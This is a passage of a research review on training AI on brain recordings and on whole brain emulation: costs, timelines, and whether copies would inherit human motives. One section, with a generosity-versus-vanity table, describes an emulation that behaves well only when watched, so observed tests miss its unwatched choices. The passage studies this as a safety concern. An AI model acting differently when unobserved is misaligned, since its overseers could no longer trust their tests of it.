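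Aquino and colleagues also replaced the brain data with random noise, and the networks did worse. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that any disturbance during training would have helped. But brain signals, unlike random noise, change smoothly and follow the timing of each trial. A useful control would keep these features while breaking the link between each signal and what the person saw, for example by shuffling the recordings between trials. The researchers suggest this kind of test and acknowledge that part of the gain may not come from information in the brain.

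### A proposal to train large models on brain data

Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using brain recordings to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's AI systems. Donoso works at Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, a company in the field.

The argument is that people's brains produce their text and other actions, so brain activity must contain whatever led to those actions, along with much that never appears in them. Someone choosing a word may consider alternatives, feel unsure or try to be polite, but the finished sentence shows only the result. Donoso hopes that training on brain recordings would give models some of this missing information and make them better at perception, planning and following human values.

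Because recordings are scarce, Donoso would save them for two steps:

- **Reinforcement learning from human brain:** Companies already train models on people's ratings of their answers. Donoso would record the raters' brains as well, and use signs of reward, confidence or surprise to supplement the ratings or decide how much weight to give them.
- **Chain of thought from human brain:** People would solve reasoning problems while researchers record signals related to how reliable their current approach seems and whether they are considering another. A model would learn from these signals when to continue and when to try something else.

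For the first step, EEG would add little to the cost of a rating session. fMRI would measure activity in the deeper reward areas but require raters to lie still in a scanner.

Donoso's evidence comes from earlier studies on narrower problems, in which researchers used fMRI and EEG to guide programs that recognize objects or sounds, and EEG signals of error and reward to train robots. Donoso finds almost nothing on reasoning and planning except Brain2Model. None of this shows that brain data would improve a large model that has already learned from most of the internet.

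Even if the brain contains the missing information, the instruments may not recover it. Donoso acknowledges that activity in a region doesn't reliably identify a single mental process. fMRI is also too slow to show which word a sign of doubt belonged to. A rater could instead just say "I'm not sure", which would be much cheaper to collect.

### What behavior alone can do

A model can imitate a lot of human behavior without any brain data. The best-known example is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They further trained a language model on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than existing psychological models did, including in some experiments unlike those in its training data. Its internal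 activity also became more similar to human brain activity, even though the training used only behavior.

Critics argued that Centaur doesn't reach its answers the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, while people typically manage about seven. A team at Zhejiang University replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to always choose option A. Centaur often kept choosing the answers people had given under the original instructions, which suggests that it relied partly on patterns it had learned from the experiments instead of on the instructions.

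Researchers have also trained smaller networks on behavior. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes one trained on 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million players of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Its predictions revealed systematic errors in a theory of how people plan. Another network, trained on about 13,000 choices between gambles, captured regularities that 21 existing theories did not.

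These datasets cover far more people than any collection of brain scans used to predict choices. But 82.8 million moves among 1.2 million players is only about 69 moves each, so researchers can learn much more from the data about players in general than about any one player. And as with Centaur, a model can predict people's answers without having the limits of memory or attention that produced them.

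### What neural data add

If the goal is a more capable AI system, brain data have to compete with more ordinary data. Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow (2026), in *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, work out an exchange rate between the two:

error(B brain samples, T task examples) = error(0 brain samples, T + ρB task examples)

ρ is the number of extra task examples that one brain sample can replace. In their model, recordings help by showing which features of an input the brain ignores, so that the learner can ignore them too. The more the task depends on features that the recordings miss, the less they are worth.

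Unless the recordings capture every feature the task needs, their total value is limited, however many researchers collect. If they are worth a million task examples, a learner that would otherwise need two million would need only one million, saving half the data. A learner that would otherwise need a billion would save only 0.1%. The theory assumes simple linear relationships, so its numbers don't apply directly to large networks. But it helps explain why brain data might be useful for a small network and make almost no difference to one trained on trillions of words.

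*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that neural data should help most with kinds of thinking that ordinary training data hardly capture. It also suggests collecting richer behavioral data, including records of how people reach a decision. Such data would be a useful comparison for Donoso's proposal, since they might supply some of the same information without a scanner.

The most careful comparison so far involves small language models. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, used fMRI scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading stories from a radio show. They trained three versions of each model, all of which continued to practice predicting text:

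| Version | Training on fMRI | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-tuned | Predict the scans well | Test whether brain data help |
| Brain-misaligned | Remove information that predicts the scans | Test whether losing that information hurts |
| Control | Same removal procedure, with the scans in shuffled order | Account for the effects of the training itself |

Across more than 200 language datasets, the brain-misaligned models generally did worse than the controls, especially on meaning and grammar, although they predicted text about equally well. The brain-tuned models did better than both in every area of language, and improved on the original models in some settings but not all.

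Shuffling the scans is a much better control than random noise, because it preserves the signals and breaks only their link to the text. But the result for the brain-misaligned models is open to interpretation. The brain's response to a sentence depends partly on the sentence's meaning and grammar, so removing everything that predicts the response would also remove some of what a model had learned about meaning and grammar from text. That can hurt performance even if the scans contain nothing that the text lacks. The gains from brain-tuning are better evidence that scans can add something, but these models were small by 2026 standards, with at most about a billion parameters.

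None of these experiments tests whether recordings help a model predict what a particular person will do, which is what matters most for emulation. Researchers could train one model on a person's writing and past choices, a second on the same data plus the person's brain recordings, and a third with the recordings shuffled. Because scanning is expensive, a fourth model should instead get as much extra behavioral data as the scanning budget could buy. Researchers would then compare all four on new choices made weeks later. If the model with the real recordings didn't beat the one with extra behavioral data, the recordings might still help reproduce the person's brain activity, but they would be a poor way to predict the person's behavior.

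## Cost and date estimates, and what counts as success

The most optimistic estimate for the activity-trained route is a human model in 2031 for $1–2 billion. An optimistic estimate for the wiring-based route is the late 2040s and tens of billions of dollars. The two dates are for different achievements, and the report with the 2031 date also contains a much later one, so the comparison is a weaker argument for training on activity than it appears.

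### Conflicting numbers from one workshop

Most cost and date estimates for the activity-trained route come from Foresight's May 2024 workshop, where participants compared several approaches. According to Rao, they estimated that a lo-fi model would take four years and at least $20 million for a mouse, five to six years and $100 million for a macaque, and seven years and $1–2 billion for a human. For a wiring-based human emulation, they estimated $2–4 billion and about ten years of research. They also listed about five years to build the first one, but didn't make clear whether these were in addition to the ten. Rao calls all of these ballpark figures and notes that not everyone agreed on them.

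The lo-fi working group's own summary, in the same report, estimates that mouse studies would cost $5–10 million and that comprehensive human modeling is 20 years away. Rao doesn't explain the conflict with the table. Perhaps a "comprehensive" model has to do more than the one in the table, and perhaps the mouse studies wouldn't cover a whole mouse. Seven years from the workshop is 2031, and 20 years is 2044. The wiring-based route would finish in 2034, or in 2039 if construction adds five years, so training on activity is not a shortcut to a human model if the working group's estimate is right.

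Rao gives no calculation behind either set of numbers. The cost estimate for the human model is 50 to 100 times the one for the mouse model, although a human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons. The participants must have expected to record people much more coarsely, or to need less data per neuron. The mouse budget is tight if the model needs recordings of single neurons. Recording every neuron once would take 10,000 OmniMouse-sized sessions, which leaves $2,000 per session for surgery, microscopes, staff and all the modeling.

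The 2023 workshop included an even earlier date, for a route that starts from a scan. Robert McIntyre of Nectome discussed uploading a human brain within five years, or by 2028, according to Foresight Institute's summary of his talk. He thought scanning every synapse would take a year and cost less than $100 million. Schons's figure for the first human connectome is at least 1,000 times higher.

### Estimates for the wiring-based route

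Schons starts with animals that have fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies and young zebrafish. A well-validated emulation of one of these could take three to eight years and about $100 million. If that works, Schons expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

These estimates come from trends in the technology and conversations with dozens of experts, and Schons describes them as optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher. The mouse brain could take ten years longer and the human brain 20 to 50 years longer, which would put the human date between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. The human budget also depends on scanning getting cheaper, because Schons estimates that the connectome alone would cost $100 billion at today's equipment prices.

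*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* accepts Schons's dates but estimates a lower price for a scan, about $4 billion, which assumes faster expansion microscopes that don't yet exist in the required form. It also includes the cost of working out how neurons change with experience, which most estimates leave out. Researchers would have to grow neurons, stimulate them, and measure what happened inside. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million measurements would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many are needed. Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the appendices with the detailed calculations, so the figures deserve some caution.

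Running the emulation would be expensive too. The memo estimates that one human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a common AI chip, which would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour at $2 per chip per hour. A model trained on neural activity could be far cheaper to run. If it were the size of a leading language model, it might need 8 to 16 chips, though nobody knows how large a model of a whole human brain would have to be.

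The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) also gives three to eight years for the fly and zebrafish, and a few decades for a human. The three matching estimates count as little more than one, because Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation* report with Schons, and the memo relies mainly on that report.

A more independent source gives much later dates. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists in late 2024. Their median estimates for a first emulation were around 2045 for *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. The worm estimate is more than a decade later than Schons's date for a fly, which has over 400 times as many neurons.

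The survey has its own weaknesses. The researchers emailed people who had published on the physical basis of memory or presented at a computational neuroscience conference, and offered them $75 or $20. Only 12% of the first group and 7% of the second responded. Few respondents are likely to have studied emulation closely, and they may have defined success more strictly.

Estimates differ even for the first step toward emulating a mouse brain, mapping its whole connectome. Schons sees a path to doing this in about five years, while the McGovern Institute at MIT reports that researchers expect to need another 10 to 15.

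| Source | Goal | Cost | Time or date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop table (Rao) | Activity-trained mouse | $20 million or more | 4 years (2028) |
| Workshop table (Rao) | Activity-trained macaque | $100 million | 5–6 years (2029–2030) |
| Workshop table (Rao) | Activity-trained human | $1–2 billion | 7 years (2031) |
| Lo-fi working group (Rao) | Mouse studies | $5–10 million | Not stated |
| Lo-fi working group (Rao) | Comprehensive human modeling | Not stated | 20 years (2044) |
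| Workshop table (Rao) | Wiring-based human | $2–4 billion | About 10 years, possibly 15 (2034–2039) |
| Schons | Wiring-based fly or zebrafish | About $100 million | 2029–2034 |
| Schons | Wiring-based mouse | About $1 billion | 2030s, or up to ten years later |
| Schons | Wiring-based human | Tens of billions | Late 2040s, or 20–50 years later |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | Worm, mouse and human | Not asked | 2045, 2065 and 2125 |

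### What exists two and a half years later

The workshop's time estimates probably run from the date of funding, and there is no public sign that anyone has put $20 million into a lo-fi mouse emulation. Counting from May 2024 is therefore a harsh test of the estimates, but it gives some idea of the pace of progress.

The lo-fi group expected a proof of principle in a non-mammal within two to four years, that is, between mid-2026 and mid-2028. The best candidate is the zebrafish model by Fatehmanesh Vegas and colleagues, which runs on its own predictions and also predicts behavior. It doesn't yet count as a proof of principle by the group's measures of success, because those include causal interventions and nobody has compared the model's simulated interventions with a live fish.

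The mouse model would be due in mid-2028, but a model of the whole mouse brain looks very unlikely by then. As of December 2026, the largest activity-trained mouse model still covers only visual cortex and forecasts one second ahead. The networks that Sourmpis and colleagues tested cover six areas of cortex, but only one task.

The human date of 2031 looks no better, because Stanford's Digital Brain Project will probably still be collecting its scans then.

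The wiring-based route isn't clearly on schedule either. Its working group expected data for a mouse connectome in two to five years, and the first two years passed without one. Schons reports that the US program now scanning part of a mouse brain aims to have the infrastructure for a complete wiring diagram by 2033.

Simulations have grown faster than the data to put in them. Dueweke (2025) describes a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Nobody has scanned a whole mouse cortex at that level of detail, so the simulated synapses can't be copied from any particular mouse.

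### Which dates would move

Suppose the activity-trained route succeeds on its supporters' schedule. How much sooner emulation arrives depends on which of four goals people have in mind.

The most modest success is a useful model of one brain region, which already exists for mouse visual cortex. A greater success would be extending the same kind of model to other regions.

The date for a convincing behavioral copy would move the most, from the 2030s to 2028 for a mouse and from the late 2040s to 2031 for a human. Mitelut's version of the Turing test would be a reasonable way to judge the mouse copy. For humans, though, the date may not depend on brain recordings. Centaur already imitates many human choices after training on behavior alone, and a language model given enough of someone's writing might pass for that person in conversation before any brain model could.

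Zanichelli and colleagues require a connectome for a model with the same causal workings as the brain, so by their definition no human emulation can come before the first human connectome. *Research Report* (2025), the web version of their study, also sets a threshold for "whole brain" of at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the volume. No recording method comes close to that in a mammal.

An activity-trained network has a better chance of meeting Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, because it might happen to learn the same rule the brain uses. But checking this would take perturbation tests, and nobody can silence neurons throughout a healthy person's brain. A model could therefore meet the definition decades before anyone could show it.

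Success would still help researchers on the wiring-based route infer what neurons do from a scan, a problem that Schons calls surprisingly underexplored. That might make the late-2040s estimate some years earlier, but somebody would still have to scan a human brain.

The hardest goal is to copy one person, including that person's memories, and none of Schons's dates apply to it. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic because researchers will have to combine data from many individuals, and calls preserving a whole identity "yet another step up the speculation ladder". At the 2024 workshop, Randall Koene set a similar goal for animals, to build a model of one particular animal that reproduces the same memory.

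Neuroscientists disagree about whether even a perfect scan would be enough for an emulation. In the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, the median respondent gave about a 40% chance that the structure of a well-preserved brain would in theory be enough to create one. Estimates of the chance that this structure would reveal any long-term memories had a similar median, but they clustered around 75% and 10%, with few in the middle.

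Activity-trained models would probably do little to bring this last date forward. The memo argues that people differ mostly in their wiring, while the rules by which neurons work and change are largely shared. Once researchers know those rules, copying someone mainly requires a scan of that person. Branwen hopes a good general model would reduce how much of each brain they have to scan, but nobody has tested this.

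### Whether the faster route redefines emulation

The case that supporters have changed what counts as success is fairly strong. The workshop table lists the two human models as if they differed only in price. But lo-fi emulation aims for a "good-enough" model of the brain, and the table includes no test that both models must pass. In 2018, Branwen didn't count the result of this method as an emulation, and since then the name has changed more than the method.

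In an interview with the Allen Institute, Schons defines emulation as "replicating the very architecture that gave rise to the behavior". Zanichelli and colleagues, in a summary of their report, compare today's AI to glass crystals that sparkle like diamonds, and emulations to diamonds grown in a lab. A model that only matches recordings would still be an imitation, though a better one, so an earlier date for building it wouldn't mean that emulation was any closer.

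Supporters can reply that they cared about what emulations could do, and that fidelity was only a means to that. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a plan to upload AI safety researchers and run them faster. At the 2023 workshop, Jacob Cannell gave two reasons for emulating brains: to preserve personal identity and to use the copies as workers. Only the first obviously requires a faithful copy. Even the strict definition from Zanichelli and colleagues lets modelers choose the level of detail, so emulations that meet it would leave things out too.

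This reply works well when users can check the model's answers. Someone who uses a model to predict how a mouse's visual cortex responds to a new film can show the film to a mouse and compare the response with the prediction. The reply works badly for an uploaded safety researcher, whose job would be to think about problems the original person never faced while being recorded. With no recording to compare against, users could trust the copy's judgment only if they had reason to think it came from the same causes as the original's.

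A model that copies human behavior without being faithful to any particular person also has to be worth its cost compared with language models, which are already good at many kinds of work. Cannell argued in 2023 that emulation makes economic sense only if it costs no more than artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can.

Forecasters could avoid much of this argument by naming a test instead of saying "emulation". For example, they could estimate when a model of the mouse brain will predict, to within 5 percentage points, how much shutting down any area of cortex changes licking. The best average error so far is 16 percentage points.

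### Comparison with AI forecasts

People who want to use emulations to make AI safer also need them before AI becomes very powerful. In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate Patel published later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

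If Patel is right, even a human model in 2031 would come too late. If Erdil's median is right, that model would arrive nine years early, but the lo-fi working group's date of 2044 and Schons's of the late 2040s would both be too late. An activity-trained human model would therefore come first only if AI develops fairly slowly and the most optimistic estimate for the model is right. It would also most likely be a behavioral copy. If the seven years start only when someone funds the project, the model would be finished in 2034 at the earliest.

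*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* reaches a similar conclusion about the wiring-based route. It estimates that AGI will arrive within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, so it finds little overlap with Schons's dates. But it says that spending on the scale of today's AI investment (hundreds of billions of dollars) could make emulation arrive much sooner.

### How much AI would speed up each route

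If AGI comes first, it could do much of the remaining work on emulation. The memo estimates that a human emulation would then take about six months if everything went right and someone spent around $10 billion on equipment, though over a year is more realistic. Researchers would need 3 to 12 months to learn how neurons change, 2 to 4 months to test the method on mice and another 2 to 4 months to scan a human brain. If expert-level AI arrives by 2030, as Patel forecasts, a wiring-based human emulation could follow in the early 2030s, at about the same time as the workshop's activity-trained one.

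Schons is more skeptical. AI will greatly speed up some steps, but there are dozens in sequence, many involve living or preserved tissue, and the chemical reactions can't be rushed. Much of the skill also comes from years of laboratory practice. The disagreement is partly about how capable the AI will be, since the memo assumes a superintelligence that removes every obstacle except the physical ones.

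The two routes would not benefit equally. If AI makes the computer work s times faster and leaves everything else alone, then

new total time = time for physical work + (time for computer work / s)

AI could reverse the order of the workshop's estimates, which are ten years for the wiring-based route and seven for the activity-trained one, if it speeds up computer work tenfold. If seven of the wiring-based route's ten years are computer work, such as tracing neurons, that route would then take 3.7 years. The activity-trained route would take 5.2 years if only two of its seven years are computer work and the rest goes to building instruments and recording.

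Invented splits like these can't settle the question, but the real costs suggest the same conclusion, because software can already do most of the proofreading that made a mouse connectome so expensive.

The physical part of a scan is also easy to divide among microscopes. The memo estimates that 16,000 microscopes could image a human brain in a year, and four times as many could do it in three months. Preparing the tissue would still take several weeks.

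Better software helps the activity-trained route less, because that route mainly lacks data. For example, Google's AI system wrote a program for the zebrafish benchmark that was only slightly more accurate than earlier ones. Carboncopies, which maintains a roadmap for brain emulation, reports that structural scanning has made extraordinary advances but that detailed recording from living brains remains difficult.

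Zanichelli and colleagues find that the capacity to collect neural data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. Sampling every mouse neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements per second, about 7,000 times as many as the million-neuron recordings capture. At that growth rate, this is about 55 years away for a mouse brain and about a century away for a human brain. AI might help engineers invent better instruments, but the physical limits of light and electrodes would still apply.

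Coarse recordings are much easier to speed up. With enough scanners, 100 people could each complete Stanford's planned 140 hours in five weeks, at four hours a day. A rich AI company could therefore collect the data for a generic, fMRI-based model very quickly. It could not speed up the recording of slow changes within one person, such as how their memories and opinions develop over a year.

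## Whether the models would have human motivations

People who work on AI safety are interested in emulation mainly because they expect a copied person to still want what people want. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* notes that a recent workshop rated emulation as potentially the most useful neuroscience-based approach to AI safety, but the least feasible. Training a model on brain activity looks more feasible than scanning a brain, but it is much less clear that it would copy a person's motivations along with their behavior.

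### The safety argument

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* summarizes three reasons the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2014 why emulation might be a safer path to powerful AI than the alternatives. First, people have a lot of experience with other people, so they could reason about how an emulated one would behave. Second, an emulation would inherit human motivations and values. Third, copying a brain takes enormous amounts of equipment, so other people could see it coming and prepare. Bostrom gave these reasons for detailed simulations of the brain's biology, not for networks trained on its activity.

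The safety case rests mostly on the inherited values. Written out as steps, the argument is:

1. People have human values, which are good enough to be worth keeping in a powerful AI.
2. A faithful copy of a person has that person's values.
3. So anyone who makes a faithful copy gets human values without having to specify them.

The conclusion is attractive because nobody knows how to write down human values completely. Rao reports that Maria Avramidou of the University of Oxford made this argument at Foresight's 2024 workshop.

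Step 1 is about people, so it doesn't depend on how the copy is made. Step 2 applies only to faithful copies. If a model follows the same rule as the brain, as the strict definition of emulation requires, then whatever makes the person care about something also operates in the model. This may not be true of a model trained on activity, because different circuits can produce the same recordings. Workshop participants seem to have noticed this difference, since the group working on wiring-based emulation considered its own approach safer than the lo-fi one.

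A model could have human motivations without matching a human brain in every respect. For example, it could process colors differently and still be kind. Supporters of activity-trained models need only claim that training on neural activity and behavior copies whatever makes a person care about things.

### Prediction, imitation and motivation

Suppose Ana visits her father in the hospital every Sunday. A model that predicts Ana's behavior can correctly predict that she will go next Sunday, and perhaps explain why, without having any tendency to go itself. Con artists, similarly, are often good at predicting what their victims want without sharing those desires. A model that imitates Ana would go to the hospital on Sunday, as she did in the training data. But if her father moved to another hospital, it might keep going to the old one, whereas a model with Ana's motivation would find out where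 he was.

Psychologists use a similar test on rats. They teach a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unattractive by pairing it with illness while the rat is away from the lever. When the rat returns, it presses less if it had been pressing to get the food, but keeps pressing if it had been doing so out of habit. Before the illness, the two kinds of rat may have behaved identically. Researchers could run the same test on an activity-trained model of a rat, as long as the test wasn't in the training data.

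The human models described so far only predict or imitate in simple ways. TRIBE predicts a viewer's brain activity and doesn't act. Centaur predicts choices, but it often kept giving the old answers after researchers changed the instructions, much like the model that goes to the wrong hospital.

The distinction would still matter if engineers turned the predictor into an agent that did whatever it predicted Ana would do. If the predictions were right in every situation, the agent would be as safe as Ana, whatever was going on inside it. But, as with the uploaded safety researcher, nobody could check the predictions in situations that the real Ana had never faced.

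### The case that motives would transfer

*Large Language Models Suggest a Path to Ems* makes the simplest case that the models would have human motivations. It proposes recording kind volunteers who aren't psychopaths and training a network on the data. It argues that if the network behaves like the volunteers, it will have good values because it is basically a copy of them.

Brain recordings matter to this argument because they show some of what happens before a choice. Two volunteers might both return a lost wallet, one immediately and the other after thinking hard about keeping it, but their brain activity beforehand would probably differ. A network that has to reproduce both the activity and the action has fewer ways to match the action without matching the motive behind it.

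*NeuroAI for AI Safety* suggests that embodied digital twins might also pick up human inductive biases, tendencies to generalize from examples in some ways rather than others. Children, for example, learn to recognize kinds of unfairness they have never been shown. A model with the same biases might extend human values to new situations roughly as people do. The paper cites studies in which models generalized more reliably when they were trained on more varied data or required to be consistent with a connectome, but it adds that there is no precise theory of when this works.

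Motivations may also be easier to detect than memories. Brain activity varies in far fewer independent ways than there are neurons. The roadmap estimates about 30 for *C. elegans*, hundreds for zebrafish, and between 10,000 and 1 million for mice. Thirst or fear changes activity across much of the brain, so a coarse recording might detect it without measuring the cells where it starts. But these estimates depend on how varied the animals' experiences and behavior were during the recordings. Human recordings have the same limit; for example, they would contain no data about anger if the volunteer never got angry in the scanner.

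This makes it plausible that brain recordings would help, but not that they would be enough. The poster admits that a damaged copy might lose its empathy or sanity. Lost empathy would be harder to notice than lost sanity, since some people have very little empathy and still talk, plan and work normally.

### Drives that recordings miss

Many basic drives depend on small structures deep in the brain. The hypothalamus, which is about the size of an almond, helps control hunger, thirst, sexual behavior, aggression and care for the young. The brainstem helps control wakefulness and reactions to pain. Recordings from human brains seldom capture either structure in detail.

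Better scanners would solve only part of this problem. In one area of the hypothalamus, neurons that promote eating are mixed in with neurons that suppress it, and a cubic millimeter of an fMRI scan combines the activity of both. If one group became more active and the other less, the scan might show no change. But people watching films in a scanner are rarely very hungry, jealous or afraid for their lives, so even a perfect scanner would rarely record these drives when they are strong.

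However, the model might not need data from the brain structures where a drive originates. An adult's loyalty to a friend or belief in honesty involves a lot of learned knowledge that probably depends heavily on the cortex. The deep structures also influence the cortex, so a network could learn their usual effects without representing them separately. This may well be enough to reproduce preferences that a person already has.

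A model trained on neural activity is more likely to reproduce a person's existing motivations than the way they form new ones. When someone falls in love or becomes a parent, the hypothalamus and other deep structures help determine what they start to care about. A model that has learned only the past effects of these structures may have nothing that does the same job. It could keep the person's existing attachments but form new ones in a way that no human would, or not form them at all.

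The wiring-based route has an advantage here because a structural scan covers the hypothalamus as well as the cortex. Andrew Payne of E11 Bio suggested a third option at the 2024 workshop. Rao reports that Payne wants to use connectomics to study the circuits behind social instincts and the control of learning, and to build AI inspired by them. Engineers would try to understand the useful human drives and rebuild them on purpose. This would take much more neuroscience than training a network on recordings, but the builders would know which drives they had included.

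### Bodies and learning

Motives depend on the rest of the body too. Hunger grows in the hours after a meal, and hormones change people's moods over hours or days. The virtual bodies that *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes for embodied digital twins consist mainly of what is needed for movement: bones, joints, muscles and the sense of where the limbs are. To make a model hungry, the builders would also have to simulate a metabolism and train the network on data from people at different levels of hunger, so that it could learn the effects of hunger signals.

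Losing some of these needs might do little harm, and an emulated safety researcher who never got hungry or tired could get more done. But nobody knows which needs an emulation can lose without affecting its other motives, and recordings of people with bodies can't settle the question. For example, people who have been in pain or danger may find it easier to sympathize with others who are. If an emulation can't feel pain or fear, its sympathy might survive for a while as a habit, then fail in situations the original person never faced.

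A brain model whose weights stay fixed can't change its values much with experience. This prevents it from gradually learning to be cruel, but also from learning from its mistakes, and it will forget a good argument as soon as the argument drops out of its input history. Such a model might still be useful for short tasks, but it would be a poor substitute for a person on a problem that takes months.

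Builders could add a standard learning algorithm, but a copy that started out human would then change in ways a human wouldn't. People who get sick several hours after trying a new food often avoid that food for years. A general-purpose algorithm wouldn't necessarily link the sickness to something that happened hours earlier, or to the food rather than whatever was on television. Guilt, grief and forgiveness also change people slowly, and nobody knows the learning rules behind them. The same risk applies to any further training in a simulator.

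### Telling goals from mistakes

One way to avoid copying a whole person would be to work out their goals from their behavior and give only the goals to an AI. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why this is harder than it sounds. They describe a person with the equation

p(R) = π

R is the person's reward function, which scores every action in every situation by how much the person wants it. The planner p turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The policy π is what the person does in each situation. An observer can see π but has to infer p and R.

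Someone who smokes every day might want to smoke and be good at getting what they want, or might want to quit but keep giving in to cravings. The behavior is the same in both cases, but a helpful AI should offer cigarettes in the first case and hide them in the second.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every possible reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner. Even the exact opposite of a person's goals can fit. Let −p be a planner that responds to any reward function as p would respond to its opposite. Then

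−p(−R) = p(R) = π

so someone who wants everything they seem to hate, and who always plans badly in exactly the right way, would behave just like the original person.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that scientists' usual preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule out the reversed one, absurd as it sounds. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. The reversed explanation needs only two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the sensible one. Some useless explanations are simpler still, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way, or that the person's only goal is to do whatever they do. A sensible explanation takes more code because it has to list human biases separately from human goals.

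The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, and there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". It also assumes the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so recording more behavior wouldn't help. The observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, such as that people who say they regret a choice usually made a mistake.

Emulation seems to avoid this problem because a copy only needs to reproduce π. If a network does what the person would do, nobody has to separate the person's goals from their mistakes. This is an advantage over inferring goals, and it is close to the safety argument's claim that nobody has to specify values.

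The problem returns if anyone tries to improve the copy. A smarter version of the smoker would be better either at finding cigarettes or at quitting, and the recordings of past behavior are equally consistent with both. The same is true of a volunteer who sometimes loses their temper with colleagues. Most people who want emulations for AI safety want them to be faster or more capable than the originals, so they would have to decide which traits to strengthen.

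Brain recordings could narrow down a person's possible goals, because they are evidence about the planner (how the person turns goals into actions) as well as the policy (what the person does). A smoker who is struggling with a craving probably has different brain activity from one who is looking forward to a cigarette. But a researcher would still have to decide which signals count as the person's real goals. The same brain produces both the craving and the wish to quit, and the recording doesn't show which one to respect.

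### A choice that no recording covers

Motives can also be ambiguous when nobody is making mistakes. Suppose a volunteer in a brain scanner makes a series of choices about sharing money with a stranger. Two models both calculate the value of each option as

value = own money + w × stranger's money

In model 1, the volunteer cares about the stranger, and w is always 0.6. In model 2, the volunteer cares about looking generous, and w is 0.6 when someone is watching and 0 when nobody is. The experimenters see every choice in the recordings, so w is 0.6 in both models in the training data.

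| Situation | Keep $10 | Share | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded: volunteer keeps $6, stranger gets $10 | 10 | 12 in both models | Shares | Shares |
| Recorded: volunteer keeps $3, stranger gets $10 | 10 | 9 in both models | Keeps $10 | Keeps $10 |
| New: same as the first, but nobody is watching | 10 | 12 in model 1, 6 in model 2 | Shares | Keeps $10 |

A model motivated by generosity and one motivated by vanity would score equally well on any held-out recording, because someone is watching in those recordings too. This is the same problem as with the unrecorded neuron C.

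Brain data might not reveal the difference either. fMRI measures changes from a baseline, so if the volunteer worries throughout the session about looking selfish, the worry becomes part of the baseline. The experimenters could vary how private the choices seem, for instance by telling volunteers that some answers are anonymous. That would probably work for this motive, if the volunteers believed it. But the experimenters would have to think of every condition that matters, and some are impossible to create. No volunteer can think at five times normal speed, make copies of themselves or control a country's computers. An emulation might be able to do all three, and its motives would matter most in those situations.

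Imitation often fails under distribution shift. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* compares the problem to that of self-driving cars, which can go wrong in rare but critical situations that their training data barely covered. Participants at the 2024 workshop listed the same risk for lo-fi emulation.

In some ways a model is easier to test than a person. Researchers can run it through thousands of situations, restart it and look at its internal activity. They can also search for situations that make it misbehave. Rao reports that Mitelut's work under the Foresight grant includes such searches on models of rodent behavior and an evaluation of ways to model rodents' rewards and values.

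But passing many tests is weaker evidence than it seems. If a model behaves well in all 1,000 independent test situations, researchers can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 0.3% of similar situations. At that rate, a copy that makes 1,000 decisions a day could still fail three times a day. If 100 copies face the same problem, they are also likely to make the same mistake, whereas 100 different people might not. The 0.3% figure applies only to situations like those tested, so if every test had an observer, it doesn't cover choices the model makes unwatched.

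### Training language models on moral brain scans

At least one team has tried to use brain data to change how AI models reason about morality. *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (Karpov, Cho and colleagues, 2024) used fMRI scans from a study by Koster-Hale and colleagues (2013). In that study, people in the scanner read short stories about moral, immoral and neutral actions, some of them accidental, and rated how acceptable each action was on a four-point scale.

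Another research group had already reduced each scan to the activity of 1,024 brain regions and published the processed data. Karpov and colleagues gave language models the same stories and trained them to predict this activity. The models were versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which are small by today's standards and better at classifying text than at writing it. For comparison, the researchers trained some models only on ETHICS, a set of everyday situations labeled right or wrong, and others on both ETHICS and the scans. They also tested the original models without extra training.

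They measured the models' accuracy on new ETHICS questions and their BrainScore, which reflects how closely a model's internal activity is related to people's brain activity in response to the same stories. If the models had learned something about human moral reasoning from the scans, both numbers should have gone up.

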